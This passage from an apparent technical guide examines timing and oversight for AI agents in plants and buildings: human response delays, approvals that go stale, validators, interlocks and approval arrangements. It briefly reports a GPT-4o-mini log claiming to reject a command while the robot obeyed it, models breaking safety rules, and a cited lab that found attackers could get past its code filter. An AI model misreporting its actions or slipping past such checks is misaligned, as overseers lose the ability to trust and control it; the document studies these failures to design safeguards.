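Engineers rarely accept a chain that only just fits the time available. Bridges usually wants the operator's allowed time to be at most half of it. He also wants the allowed time to be longer than five minutes for work done entirely in the control room, and longer than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) discusses the same 50% rule for automatic safety functions and treats it as a judgement about how cautious to be, not a calculated result. The chilled room fails that rule, since half of 60 minutes is 30 and the chain takes 40. To pass, the manager would have to answer within 15 minutes. The owner might reasonably accept 20 spare minutes for a room full of vaccines, but that margin would be harder to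 defend if the harm were a release of toxic gas.

The reactor fails this test more clearly. Suppose it loses cooling and its temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. If the alarm sounds at 86 °C and the reaction becomes unstoppable at 100 °C, the operator has seven minutes. Half of that is three and a half minutes, which is below Bridges's minimum, so an interlock has to respond to the loss of cooling, whatever the agent or the operator does.

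Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults around a distillation column in a real plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one, a compressor overheated after losing its refrigerant. In another, pressure rose in the column, and in the third, liquid drained out of its base. All three left operators far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guide recommends for responding to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three alarms could count as an effective protection layer.

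### Why slow cases matter more than averages

Harm happens when the chain takes too long, and an average doesn't show how often that happens. Suppose a manager answers 19 messages in ten minutes each and sleeps through the twentieth for five hours. Her average is under 25 minutes, well within the chilled room's 45-minute limit, but she would still lose the vaccines one time in 20. A colleague who always takes 20 to 30 minutes would never lose any.

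The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 out of 100 cases finish, is a better figure to design with. A manager who takes that long is slow, but not unusually so. It is still a lenient standard for dangerous actions, because one case in 20 takes longer.

Adding up each step's 95th-percentile time can also mislead. Suppose each of five steps is far too late 4% of the time, independently of the others. Each step's 95th percentile doesn't reflect these delays, but at least one step will be late in 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of cases. In practice the slow steps often coincide, because a network fault can delay both the sensor reading and the message about it. Timing the whole chain from end to end, many times, including at three in the morning, is therefore safer.

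### How long the model takes

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes a benchmark that timed language models for humanoid robots that work beside people. Each model received written safety rules, such as stopping when the camera disconnects and keeping to 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre. In each of 40 sessions, a model handled 100 operator commands, with scripted sensor readings in place of a real robot. For the camera rule, the benchmark allowed 500 milliseconds between the disconnection and the last movement command.

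These are the delays per command when the models kept the full history of the session:

| Model | Median delay | 95th percentile | Safety-rule violations in five sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| qwen3:8b, running on a local computer | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 156 |

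The cloud models' median response times are roughly nine to twelve times the 500-millisecond window. The local model's is two and a half times the window, but it broke far more rules than the others. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures will have changed. But a cloud model would need to be about ten times faster for its typical response to fit the window, and its slow responses would still miss it. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed monitors on the robot should enforce rules this urgent.

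Among the cloud models in the table, GPT-4o-mini has the shortest median time but the longest 95th percentile, and the reverse is true of Gemini. A designer with a ten-second allowance would therefore pick the wrong model by comparing medians.

The cloud figures depend on prompt caching, in which the provider reuses earlier work on the unchanging part of the instructions. Delays can be much longer without it. In an earlier Claude session without caching, the median delay was 48.3 seconds, and the delay grew from 17.6 seconds early on to 85 seconds near the end as the conversation got longer.

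Trimming old messages shortened the median delay for every cloud model, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's violations from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A designer who speeds up an agent this way therefore has to test its decisions again. In an early Gemini session, the model called the stop command hundreds of times and never finished its reply. Bajrami and colleagues then capped tool calls at 20 per command, and the models still hit the cap 21 times in two later sessions. For this reason, a chain that contains a language model needs a time limit even if its typical delay is short.

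In one logged case, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected a command while the robot moved at the requested speed. A person reading only this message would have seen no reason to intervene, however quickly it arrived.

For heating and refrigeration, a delay of five or even 50 seconds hardly matters. Most agents in commercial use can also tolerate such delays. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of the deployed agents in their survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Those agents mostly do office work, where a late answer wastes someone's time but causes no physical damage.

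### How long residents and on-call staff take

The person is usually the slowest part of the process. Evidence on ordinary phone notifications gives a rough idea of how quickly residents would answer a home agent. Heinisch, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time*, followed 18 people for five weeks and recorded how soon they opened the app that sent each of 40,290 notifications.

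| Time since the notification | Share answered |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 54% |
| 1 hour | 76% |
| 1 day | 94% |

The median was therefore under five minutes, while the 95th percentile was more than a day. A designer who looked only at the median would miss these long delays. At these rates, close to half of the leak messages would go unanswered for at least five minutes, and the manager of the chilled room would exceed her 45-minute allowance about a quarter of the time.

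Differences between individuals matter just as much. One participant answered 87% of notifications within an hour and another only 32%, so a time allowance that suits one household may not work for another. An agent could instead measure how quickly its own resident answers over the first few weeks and set the allowance from that.

These figures are an imperfect guide because the participants were university workers aged 25 to 41, and most of the notifications were routine. A loud and unusual alarm would probably get a faster reaction, but deciding whether to shut off the water takes longer than opening an app.

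Response time also depends on the channel. *NotiMind* (2017) cites a study in which the median response time at weekends was 3.5 minutes for messaging apps and 27.7 minutes for email. Timing matters too. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) describes a test with more than 680,000 users in which choosing a better moment for notifications cut the mean response time from 54 minutes to 27. An agent can wait for a good moment to ask about tomorrow's charging schedule, but for anything urgent, that wait counts towards the total response time.

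Fertility clinics have a similar problem to the warehouse's, because they keep frozen samples in tanks that can fail at night. *Comprehensive assessment of cryogenic storage risk and quality management concerns*, a guide for their laboratories, suggests that the person on call should ideally respond within 15 to 60 minutes, depending on how far away they live, and warns that samples may already be compromised after an hour's drive. The warehouse manager can approve a backup unit from bed, but if the vaccines have to be carried to another room, her drive adds to the time before the remedy takes physical effect.

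Sometimes nobody visibly responds to an alarm. *Vaccine management practices among healthcare workers in Morogoro, Tanzania* reports on five health facilities whose vaccine refrigerators had gone above 8 °C. The refrigerators' loggers had recorded 19 high-temperature alarms, and staff had entered none of them in the monitoring charts. One refrigerator had spent a total of 281 hours above the limit, which suggests that staff missed a good deal, though they may have acted on some alarms without writing them down. So the designer has to plan for what the agent does when nobody answers.

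### How long control-room operators take

When an operator is already at the screen, no time is spent reaching one. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports trials in which people working alongside a web-browsing agent spent an average of about 24 seconds intervening in one arrangement and 14 in another. Those people could see each step on the page, but in a chemical plant a mistake often shows up later.

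*Shadow operator* (2023) measured this delay in training for air-separation plants, which split air into oxygen, nitrogen and other gases. An automated operator deliberately made wrong decisions, and two human operators had to take control from it quickly. Across three tasks, the shortest gap between a wrong decision and the takeover was 114 seconds, partly because the effects of a bad decision take a while to appear. Two operators are too few to show much about the typical delay, but the result suggests that a person on the loop needs minutes to take over, even when doing so quickly is their only task.

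Diagnosis takes even longer. Bridges cites nuclear-industry estimates that control-room staff have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis given ten minutes and a 99% chance given 40. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* cites an International Atomic Energy Agency report recommending that operators complete their diagnosis within 15 minutes of the first indication. In his own method, Bridges allows five minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process and ten minutes in a complex one. He does not count the operator as a safeguard against a fault that nobody has seen before.

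That last rule is awkward, because an agent such as Xia's is most likely to need help in unfamiliar situations. If it passes an unfamiliar fault to the operator, the designer should not assume that ten minutes will be enough.

Time pressure also makes answers worse. In Bridges's calculation, an operator with about two-thirds of the usual time is ten times as likely to make an error as one with the usual time. An operator with more than four times the usual time, and more than 20 minutes in total, is a tenth as likely. These multipliers are rough and come from a simplified method for nuclear plants, but they give an agent reason to ask early, since a person with an hour to respond is likely to give a better answer than one with ten minutes.

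Better displays help in some cases. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the recovery steps. It shortened their reaction times in the two simpler faults, both involving tank pressure. Reaction times did not differ significantly in the hardest fault, when the reactor was overheating, alarms flooded the screen and operators most needed help.

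GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that response times to pipeline incidents in the United States ranged from minutes to days. After a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people, the operator took 95 minutes to stop the gas, according to Inside Climate News' *Safety Compromised by Missing Rules on Oil and Gas Pipelines, GAO Says*. Some of that delay was physical, since pipelines may have valves that someone has to drive to and close by hand.

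Figures from other industries can rule out an unworkable arrangement, but they cannot show that a particular crew is fast enough. Bridges prefers on-site drills and counts a correct response that comes too late as a failure. He usually aims for at least nine correct responses in ten. An operator who meets that target reduces the risk tenfold, which is useful but much less than a good interlock achieves.

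### Approvals that go out of date

An answer that arrives before the harm can still be wrong if the person approved the action for conditions that no longer exist. This is called a stale approval. For example, an operator might approve raising the reactor temperature to 82 °C while the cooling valve is 60% open. If the agent does this 20 minutes later, when the valve is 90% open, the change is no longer safe, even though the operator approved it.

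In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often this happens in five simulators of self-adjusting computer systems: a network of wireless sensors, a cloud-computing system, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an image-recognition service and a job dispatcher. Each has a controller that proposes actions while conditions change, though none is a building or a plant.

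The replay method uses a fixed program to check whether an action was acceptable when the controller proposed it. The same program then checks the unchanged action against the conditions a few steps later in the same recording. If the two verdicts differ, the first has gone out of date.

The share of verdicts that had changed after eight steps ranged from 5.3% for the job dispatcher to 48.4% for the sensor network. A step is one cycle of the controller, so eight steps would take two seconds in a system that acts four times a second, or 40 minutes in one that acts every five minutes. Some approvals became wrong, which is dangerous, and some rejections became unnecessary, which only wastes an opportunity.

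The effect of waiting longer depended on the system. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and the cloud system, it was already near 48% after one step and barely changed with longer waits. In systems like these, a faster approver would help little, and the agent needs a fresh check when it acts.

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval an expiry time. The reasoning is short. Suppose a reading is a distance *m* inside its limit and changes by at most *b* per minute. After *t* minutes it has moved by at most *b* × *t*, so it cannot have crossed the limit as long as *b* × *t* ≤ *m*. Rearranging gives

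validity time = *m* ÷ *b* = safety margin ÷ rate of change

Nobody knows the maximum rate in advance, so the method uses a running average of recent changes that gives the latest change a weight of 10%. It also caps the validity time, so that a reading that happens to be steady does not produce an approval that lasts for days.

In an illustrative case, the air in a frozen-fish store is at −21 °C and the alarm limit is −18 °C. A loading door is open, and the air is warming by 0.2 °C a minute. At that rate it will reach the limit in 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 minutes. The agent asks the manager to approve a defrost, which will add heat and is acceptable only if the air is below the limit when the defrost starts. The approval is therefore valid for 15 minutes.

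Those 15 minutes start when the agent takes the reading, not when the manager replies. If she answers after ten minutes, the agent has five left to act. If she takes 25, as in the chilled room, her approval expires before she gives it, and the agent has to take a new reading and ask again. A manager who regularly takes 25 minutes could never approve this defrost while the door stays open.

In the simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had expired after eight steps. The expiry rule reduced this range to between 0% and 1.8%.

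A rule can also achieve a low rate by discarding nearly every approval, so its effect on performance matters too. Shraga and colleagues checked this only in the sensor network, where their rule eliminated expired approvals and the system's average performance score stayed at −960. Cancelling every approval after a fixed age reduced the score to −1,200. This is some evidence against a blanket rule such as "all approvals last five minutes", though it comes from a single simulator.

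The study tested only automated approvers. In the main experiment, the checking program itself gave the approvals, so all were correct at first. A separate test used four language models as approvers in the sensor network, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong eight steps later. These figures include approvals that were wrong from the start. The same problem should affect human approvers, who usually take much longer, but it is unknown how often it would happen in a real warehouse or plant.

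The estimate is also unreliable when the warming rate changes suddenly. Suppose that five minutes after the reading, someone opens a second door and the fish store starts warming by 1 °C a minute. The air is at −20 °C by then and reaches the limit two minutes later, seven minutes into an approval that was supposed to last 15. Recalculating only partly corrects the error, because the running average responds slowly. After one minute of fast warming, 1 °C of margin is left, but the average has risen only to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 °C a minute, so the formula gives about three and a half minutes when the true figure is one. The agent's software should therefore repeat the check immediately before starting the defrost, even if the approval has not expired.

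## Limits and checks that work without a person

When nobody can answer in time, software has to check the agent's actions instead. In most research systems for industrial plants, the language model proposes an action, a validator accepts or rejects it, and conventional controllers carry out the accepted actions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a planner without authority to execute anything. A validator is also useful where a person approves actions, because it removes some bad proposals before anyone has to read them.

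### From proposal to valve

Suppose the agent in the chemical plant wants to raise the reactor from 80 °C to 82 °C. With illustrative figures, the proposal goes through these steps:

1. The agent picks a command from a fixed list. The list has a command that sets the reactor temperature between 78 °C and 82 °C, but none that moves the cooling valve.
2. The validator checks range and rate. The value is in range, but the plant allows only 1 °C per half hour, so the validator rejects the proposal and returns the reason.
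3. The agent tries again with 81 °C.
4. The validator simulates the new proposal. The cooling valve would open from 60% to 78%, which is below the plant's limit of 85%, so the validator accepts.
5. The software writes the setpoint, and the temperature controller adjusts the cooling valve.
6. If the reactor overheats anyway, an interlock cuts off the feed, whatever the agent and the validator are doing.

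The fixed list is called a bounded action interface. The agent cannot issue a command outside the listed actions and ranges. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave an agent such an interface to a simulated chemical plant. The agent could change any of nine setpoints but had no command for moving a valve. It could also switch on two protective control functions, run one of four prepared procedures (such as a staged 25% production cut), order a shutdown, or do nothing.

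Withholding a command from an agent is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to use it, because the model can ignore an instruction. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a real coating machine with powers bounded "by construction rather than by instruction". Its commands also pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels, so the agent can't do anything that the interlocks would stop a person from doing. In the house, the agent could have a command for setting the temperature but no tool for deleting automation rules, so it couldn't delete the frost rule.

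Free-form code is much harder to limit than a list. The same paper cites a physics laboratory that lets a language model write control code and filters the code before it runs. The laboratory attacked its own filter with 1,932 scripts and found that attackers could get past the stage that inspects code without running it. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a separate test.

### Checking range and rate

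*Narrow and Deep (2026)* describes these checks on real equipment, an industrial air-drying system at a test plant. Every setpoint change goes through one piece of code, which checks in order that:

- the setpoint is on the list for this run;
- the value is within its permitted range;
- no person has changed the plant's settings recently;
- the change respects limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and the cumulative change, and enough time has passed since the last one.

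The code then writes the value, reads it back and records the command, including any refusal. The check for recent human changes is easy to forget. If an operator lowers a setpoint because she has smelled solvent, then without the check the agent might raise it again five minutes later because the readings look normal.

### Simulating the action

Some harmful commands pass every range check because the harm depends on how the plant responds. A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a computer model, applies the proposed action and checks the result. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), the simulation includes the fault, the starting conditions, the timing of each action and the relevant interlocks. The validator then applies fixed rules to the result, so the final decision does not depend on a language model's output.

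Alhazmi's validator simulates six hours twice, once with the proposed action and once with no action. It rejects the proposal in any of these cases:

- the action would cause a shutdown and doing nothing would not;
- both would, but the action would bring the shutdown more than six minutes closer;
- the action would cut the pressure or temperature margin below a set minimum, and by more than doing nothing would.

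During a fault, it makes sense to compare each proposed action with doing nothing. Every option may look bad at that point, and a validator that accepted only perfectly safe results would then reject them all.

A badly placed limit can still block normal work. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a simulation check with nine constraints on a simulated distillation column. Of the check's 590 interventions, 534 came from cases where the target for normal operation sat exactly on a safety limit, so the check kept stopping the agent from doing what its operators wanted. Engineers have to leave room between the target and the limit before they switch on such a check.

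An ordinary program, rather than a language model, needs to solve the equations in the simulation. In experiments with two small laboratory heaters, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, found that models sometimes ignored heat losses or took one large calculation step where many small ones were necessary. In one case, a model predicted a temperature rise of nearly 4 °C over 27 seconds, when the correct figure was about half a degree. The models tested date from 2024 and earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but there is still no good reason to have a model estimate results that a program can compute.

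### Limiting the retries

After a rejection, the agent can usually try again. Vyas and Mercangöz tested how much retries help by having models find a route from a fault to normal operation through a map of 4 to 25 plant states. A program checked each step and reported the errors. GPT-4o's first route was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on map size, and it always found a valid one within five retries. Even with retries, a small Llama model found a valid route in only 30% of cases on the two largest map sizes, and it often repeated routes it had been told to avoid. An ordinary search program would solve all of these problems, so although the results show how well retries repair a model's errors, they aren't evidence that a plant needs a language model for this job.

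Retries also take time, and the state of the equipment changes while they run. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds in a simulation that paused while the model worked. The heaters stayed on during the wait, so the readings no longer matched the model's predictions, which led to more retries.

The design needs a limit on retries and a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. Vyas and colleagues recommend feedback that states which limit the proposal broke, by how much and on which device. They also suggest stopping when the same type of error keeps recurring, however many retries have been made. Control should then pass to a fallback that engineers have prepared. *From Detection to Action* sets a time limit instead, after which the plant's safety system takes over.

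Some research code is much less safe. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) write in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* that a safety system takes over when retries run out, but their published pseudocode sends the rejected action to the plant. In the heater experiments, the software likewise applied the best action found so far. This does little harm in a laboratory, but anyone who reuses such code has to change that line, because otherwise any action can reach the plant once the agent has used up its retries.

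### Interlocks below the agent

Interlocks have to work even if everything above them fails. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 interlocks that the agents cannot change or bypass. One simulated fault makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, which misleads the ordinary controller but not the interlocks, because they use the true pressure. A real interlock has no access to the true pressure, so it needs its own sensor, which can also fail.

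An interlock also depends on working equipment. In another simulated fault, a hydrogen vent opens only 20%. The interlock can command it to open fully, but the gas still can't escape fast enough.

### Rules or simulation

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues compares validators that apply rules with validators that run a simulation. It reports no performance figures, but it is the clearest available guide to choosing between them.

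| | Rule-based validator | Simulation-based validator |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Devices that do not exist, wrong valves for a route, values out of range, forbidden steps | Setpoints the equipment cannot reach, recoveries that take too long, limits crossed later |
| Costs | Almost nothing per check, so many retries are possible | A simulation per check, so few retries are possible, plus the work of building and updating a plant model |
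| Misses | Effects that develop over time, and anything no rule covers | Faults and disturbances missing from the model, and effects after the simulation ends |

In the tutorial's reactor, deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, and the cooling valve opens further to compensate until it is fully open. A request for a lower temperature is then within range and passes every rule, but the reactor cannot reach that temperature. A simulation would show this, and also that reducing the feed would let the reactor reach it. Many plants need both validators, with rules checking a change of operating mode and a simulation checking the setpoints within the new mode.

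Rules reliably catch the errors their writers anticipated. The validator in Schall's *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) reads the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing of its pipes, valves and sensors. It checks that a device exists, that software can move it, and that the command fits the position the device takes when it fails. It also checks what the command would affect downstream, and has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

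Schall's validator caught every error of the types it covers, both in a test with 43 specially written proposals and in 50 runs with a real model. The model made unsafe proposals in up to 70% of runs in the worst scenario. These results show that the code works, but they give no information about errors outside the rules, which are the main concern in a new plant.

*OperAItor* measures whether validators keep a plant running. Vyas and Mercangöz put four fairly small models through 20 fault scenarios with five validation set-ups: none, a second language model as judge, a simulation, rules, and rules combined with a simulation. Without any agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With validation, three of the models had 5 to 8 stops. In four scenarios that involved lost condenser cooling, no single action the researchers tested could have kept the plant running.

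The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, shows most clearly what the validator adds. It had 13 stops without validation, 7 with rules and 15 with the language-model judge. A difference of two stops in 20 scenarios is too small to show that the judge did harm, but nothing here suggests that it helped.

These figures somewhat favour the simulation-based validators because their simulation matched the simulated plant exactly, which no model of a real plant does. The simulated plant also paused while the agents decided.

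### Alhazmi's experiment

Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, asked whether an agent could handle emergencies that plants normally leave to control-room operators. The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that control engineers have used for decades and that is based on a real chemical plant. The simulated plant becomes unstable without control, and interlocks shut it down (a "trip") if pressure, temperature or a vessel's level crosses a limit.

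There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, which gives 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours:

- five scenarios with disturbances that basic control could handle alone;
- five with disturbances that led basic control to a trip;
- three with a change of product grade (the product's composition) that basic control could not achieve.

The software called the model when an alarm sounded and for a check every two hours, up to 12 times per episode. The model received a written summary of the active alarms, the trends and the estimated time until each limit would be reached. It could test an action in a simulator before proposing it. It then returned one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action, which took effect after an assumed delay of three minutes.

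In one episode, the mixture of raw materials went wrong, and under basic control alone the plant tripped after about six hours. When the model was used, it identified the problem from a pressure alarm at 2.9 hours, switched on a function that corrects the mixture, cut production and adjusted the reactor's level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours.

| Control | Trips in 39 episodes | Proposals rejected by range and rate checks | Model cost per episode |
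|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 15 | – | – |
| Full conventional control | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 13 | $0.07 |

Alhazmi chose the severity of the disturbances beforehand so that basic control would trip in all 15 episodes and full conventional control would trip in none. The 15 trips are therefore not an estimate of how often basic control fails.

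The four model configurations had three trips in 156 episodes, each for a different reason:

- **Wrong diagnosis.** Sonnet 5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve when the mixture of raw materials was wrong. It switched on the wrong protective function and kept adjusting setpoints until a vessel overfilled. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the same episode correctly and kept the plant running.
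- **Needless action.** GLM-5.2 took a harmless variation in the feed for several faults at once. Its corrections drained a vessel until the low-level interlock acted. It should have done nothing.
- **A correct diagnosis abandoned.** GLM-5.2 recognised a problem with the mixture and responded well. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and its new corrections overfilled a vessel.

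Alhazmi's statistics imply that the last of these trips happened during a grade change, which the plant would have survived under basic control. If so, the plant would have kept running without an agent in two of the three episodes that ended in a trip. The model could also have called for an orderly shutdown before each trip but never did. The study counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, so it gives little information about whether an agent can tell when to stop a plant.

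Across the four configurations, the agents intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, and the plant tripped in one of those 42. Needless interventions matter because harmless disturbances are usually much more frequent than dangerous ones. One trip in 60 episodes is too little data for a reliable rate, but if that rate held, it would cancel the agents' benefit in a plant with about 60 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one.

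When the plant was supposed to change grade, from a product with 54% of one component to one with 40%, Sonnet 5 at high effort did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them, although it did state differences for the safety limits. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade in all nine grade-change episodes, and the average error fell from 4.8 points to 0.3. The missed grade changes had counted as successes because the study's main measure was only whether the plant kept running within its safety limits.

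Designers therefore need to review the summary as carefully as the model. An agent in the warehouse could fail in the same way if it received the air temperature and the setpoint but no estimate of the fish's temperature.

### What the model and the validator contributed

Alhazmi concludes that a general-purpose model can do this work without a person, and that the good results came from the model's own decisions. To test the second point, Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes without the simulation check and then without any validator, and the plant stayed within its limits every time.

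That is good evidence about Sonnet 5 at high effort, but this configuration needed the validator least. In the main run, the simulation check rejected nothing, and the range and rate checks rejected three proposals that were at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had 27 rejections. The agent also kept its bounded interface and its own access to the simulator throughout. These results and those for Llama 3.2 3B in *OperAItor* suggest that a validator matters more for weaker models. It is worth keeping for a strong model too, since it adds little overhead and a provider may replace the model without notice.

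The model's contribution is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Alhazmi wrote a simple table of rules, such as cutting production when pressure is critical and switching on the protective functions when alarms persist. With the same summary and interface, the table kept the plant running as well as the model did. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where a set of rules already covers the problem, and judged by the study's main measure, rules cover this benchmark.

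The model was much better at diagnosis, naming the right cause in all 15 episodes that tripped basic control, against 2 for the rule table. A correct diagnosis is valuable to the crew who have to repair the fault. But the scoring was generous, because it counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the model's answers during an episode matched, and the model's final answers were less accurate.

Rules were enough because the agent's main task was to notice that it should switch one of the two protective functions back on. Engineers had designed both long before, as part of the plant's published control strategy, and Alhazmi switched them off to create the basic control. The study did not test emergencies without a prepared response, which are the cases where a plant most needs an experienced operator. It also did not compare the agent with human operators, so the result cannot show that the agent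 is as good as the person it would replace.

Rosenthal's distillation experiment gives another reason to limit the agent to this kind of role. In the experiment, a language model chose new setpoints every five minutes without a validator. It reached new targets more accurately than conventional control, but its accumulated error was about ten times as large when countering disturbances. These models seem better suited to switching on a well-designed function after an alarm than to making continuous corrections.

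### How acceptable actions add up to a trip

In all three failures Alhazmi reports, the harmful actions had passed the validator. The validator checks one action at a time, and in both of GLM-5.2's failures the harm built up over a series of individually acceptable actions.

For example, a vessel might have room for 28 m³ more liquid when the agent makes a change that adds 4 m³ an hour. A six-hour simulation predicts a rise of 24 m³, which fits, so the validator accepts the change, although the vessel will be full after seven hours. Two hours later, there is room for only 20 m³, and a trip will follow in five hours even if the agent does nothing more. The validator now compares each new proposal with that worse starting point. Under Alhazmi's rule, an action may bring a trip up to six minutes closer, so ten actions could each bring it five minutes closer and all pass, for a total of 50 minutes.

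The simulation can also be wrong in the same direction each time. Alhazmi's simulator was not given the true disturbance, which a simulator in a real plant would not have either, and it sometimes predicted that an action was safe when the action later contributed to a trip. One such error may be small, but an agent that acts on it eight times can use up the whole margin.

Limits on the total change over a period help, and the air-drying system in *Narrow and Deep* has them. In a warehouse, for example, the agent might be allowed to move the air setpoint by at most 1 °C at a time and 3 °C a day. But such limits could get in the way in a real emergency, which may need several large changes in a row. Vyas and colleagues propose watching the plant after each action and comparing its behavior with the simulation's prediction. If a vessel fills faster than predicted, the software can block further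 changes before the difference becomes dangerous. Alhazmi also names checks on the whole course of events as the next step, but did not test any.

### The agencies' caution and the simulation result

Alhazmi's agent controlled a plant during emergencies with no person in the loop, which CISA and its partner agencies advise against. The result weakens one of their reasons, that language models are too unreliable for such decisions. The agencies published their advice in December 2025 without reporting any trials, and Alhazmi tested newer models in July 2026.

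The experiment did not test their other reasons. The simulated plant had no attackers, no false sensor readings and no gradual wear that would make the agent's model of the plant outdated. The assumed three-minute delay never varied. There were also no operators whose manual skills could decline.

The agencies also tell owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. In this case full conventional control would, since it also had no trips. In the episodes that tripped basic control, the agent ran the plant with about 19% less of one raw material, which usually means less product. A plant that already has full conventional control would gain mainly the diagnosis, which the agent can provide without permission to change anything. The case for letting the agent act is stronger in emergencies that no engineer has prepared for, but neither the agencies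 nor Alhazmi offers evidence about how it would perform in them.

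## Asking a person to approve, veto or correct an action

A validator can check only what engineers have built into it. The warehouse manager may know things that no sensor reports, for example that a truck of fish arrives at four or that one compressor has sounded wrong since Tuesday. The main reason to ask her is to use this knowledge in the decision. There are five common ways to ask, and the designer can choose a different one for each row of the action list.

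| Arrangement | What it catches | Delay it adds | Actions it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A command that is wrong for the situation | Seconds at a screen, minutes to hours on call | Medium and high grades, if they are rare and can wait | The person approves by habit or answers too late |
| Approval of a whole plan | Wrong goals, missing steps, a bad order | One wait for the whole plan | Medium grades in stable conditions | Conditions change, or the commands differ from the plan |
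| Standing permission within limits | Anything outside the limits | None | Low grades, and ranges that engineers have shown to be safe | The limits are too wide, or small changes add up |
| Veto window | Mistakes that someone sees in time | The whole window, unless someone approves early | Low grades, and medium ones if the harm is reversible | Nobody reads the message |
| Review and correction afterwards | Slow or repeated mistakes | None before the action, often hours before the correction | Low grades, and any other action as an extra check | The damage is already done |

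Most products combine several forms of oversight. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products, including several for writing software. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let users write rules for it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found a similar mix of limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and later review.

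### Approving each action

Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski (*Applied Sciences*, 2026) describe a strict form of human approval for factories. A language model reads a machine's technical data from a standard digital description and proposes an action. The machine's controller offers only prepared functions and keeps them within its own safety limits. A cryptographic gate blocks every physical action until the system has a person's documented authorisation.

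The researchers tested the design in a laboratory on a maintenance task and a scheduling task. The software took 1.7 seconds on the maintenance task and about 15 seconds on the scheduling task. Waiting for human approval added roughly 13 and 47 seconds, bringing the totals to 14.9 and 62 seconds. Experts estimated that, by hand, the maintenance task takes about 8 minutes and the scheduling task 25 to 40 minutes. Each measured time comes from one scripted run with one person's answer. The runs show that the approval step works, but not how long operators usually take or whether they would notice a wrong proposal.

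Part of the motivation for the approval gate was a survey of 117 people in industry, 47% of whom said that human oversight is irreplaceable. The survey measured opinion, not how well approval works. A better argument for the gate is that it records who authorised an action and when, so investigators can check this after an accident, although the record cannot show whether that person understood what they were approving.

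Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed Osprey, a framework for running language-model agents on large control systems. The laboratory uses it daily in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. According to *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), every step that controls the machine needs explicit approval, while analyses that only read data run without it.

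The framework's documentation, Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, gives the order of checks when the agent tries to change a setting:

1. A master switch blocks all changes unless the laboratory has turned them on.
2. A limits check compares the value with the minimum, maximum and largest permitted step for that channel, the address of a single setting or reading.
3. The operator approves or rejects the change.

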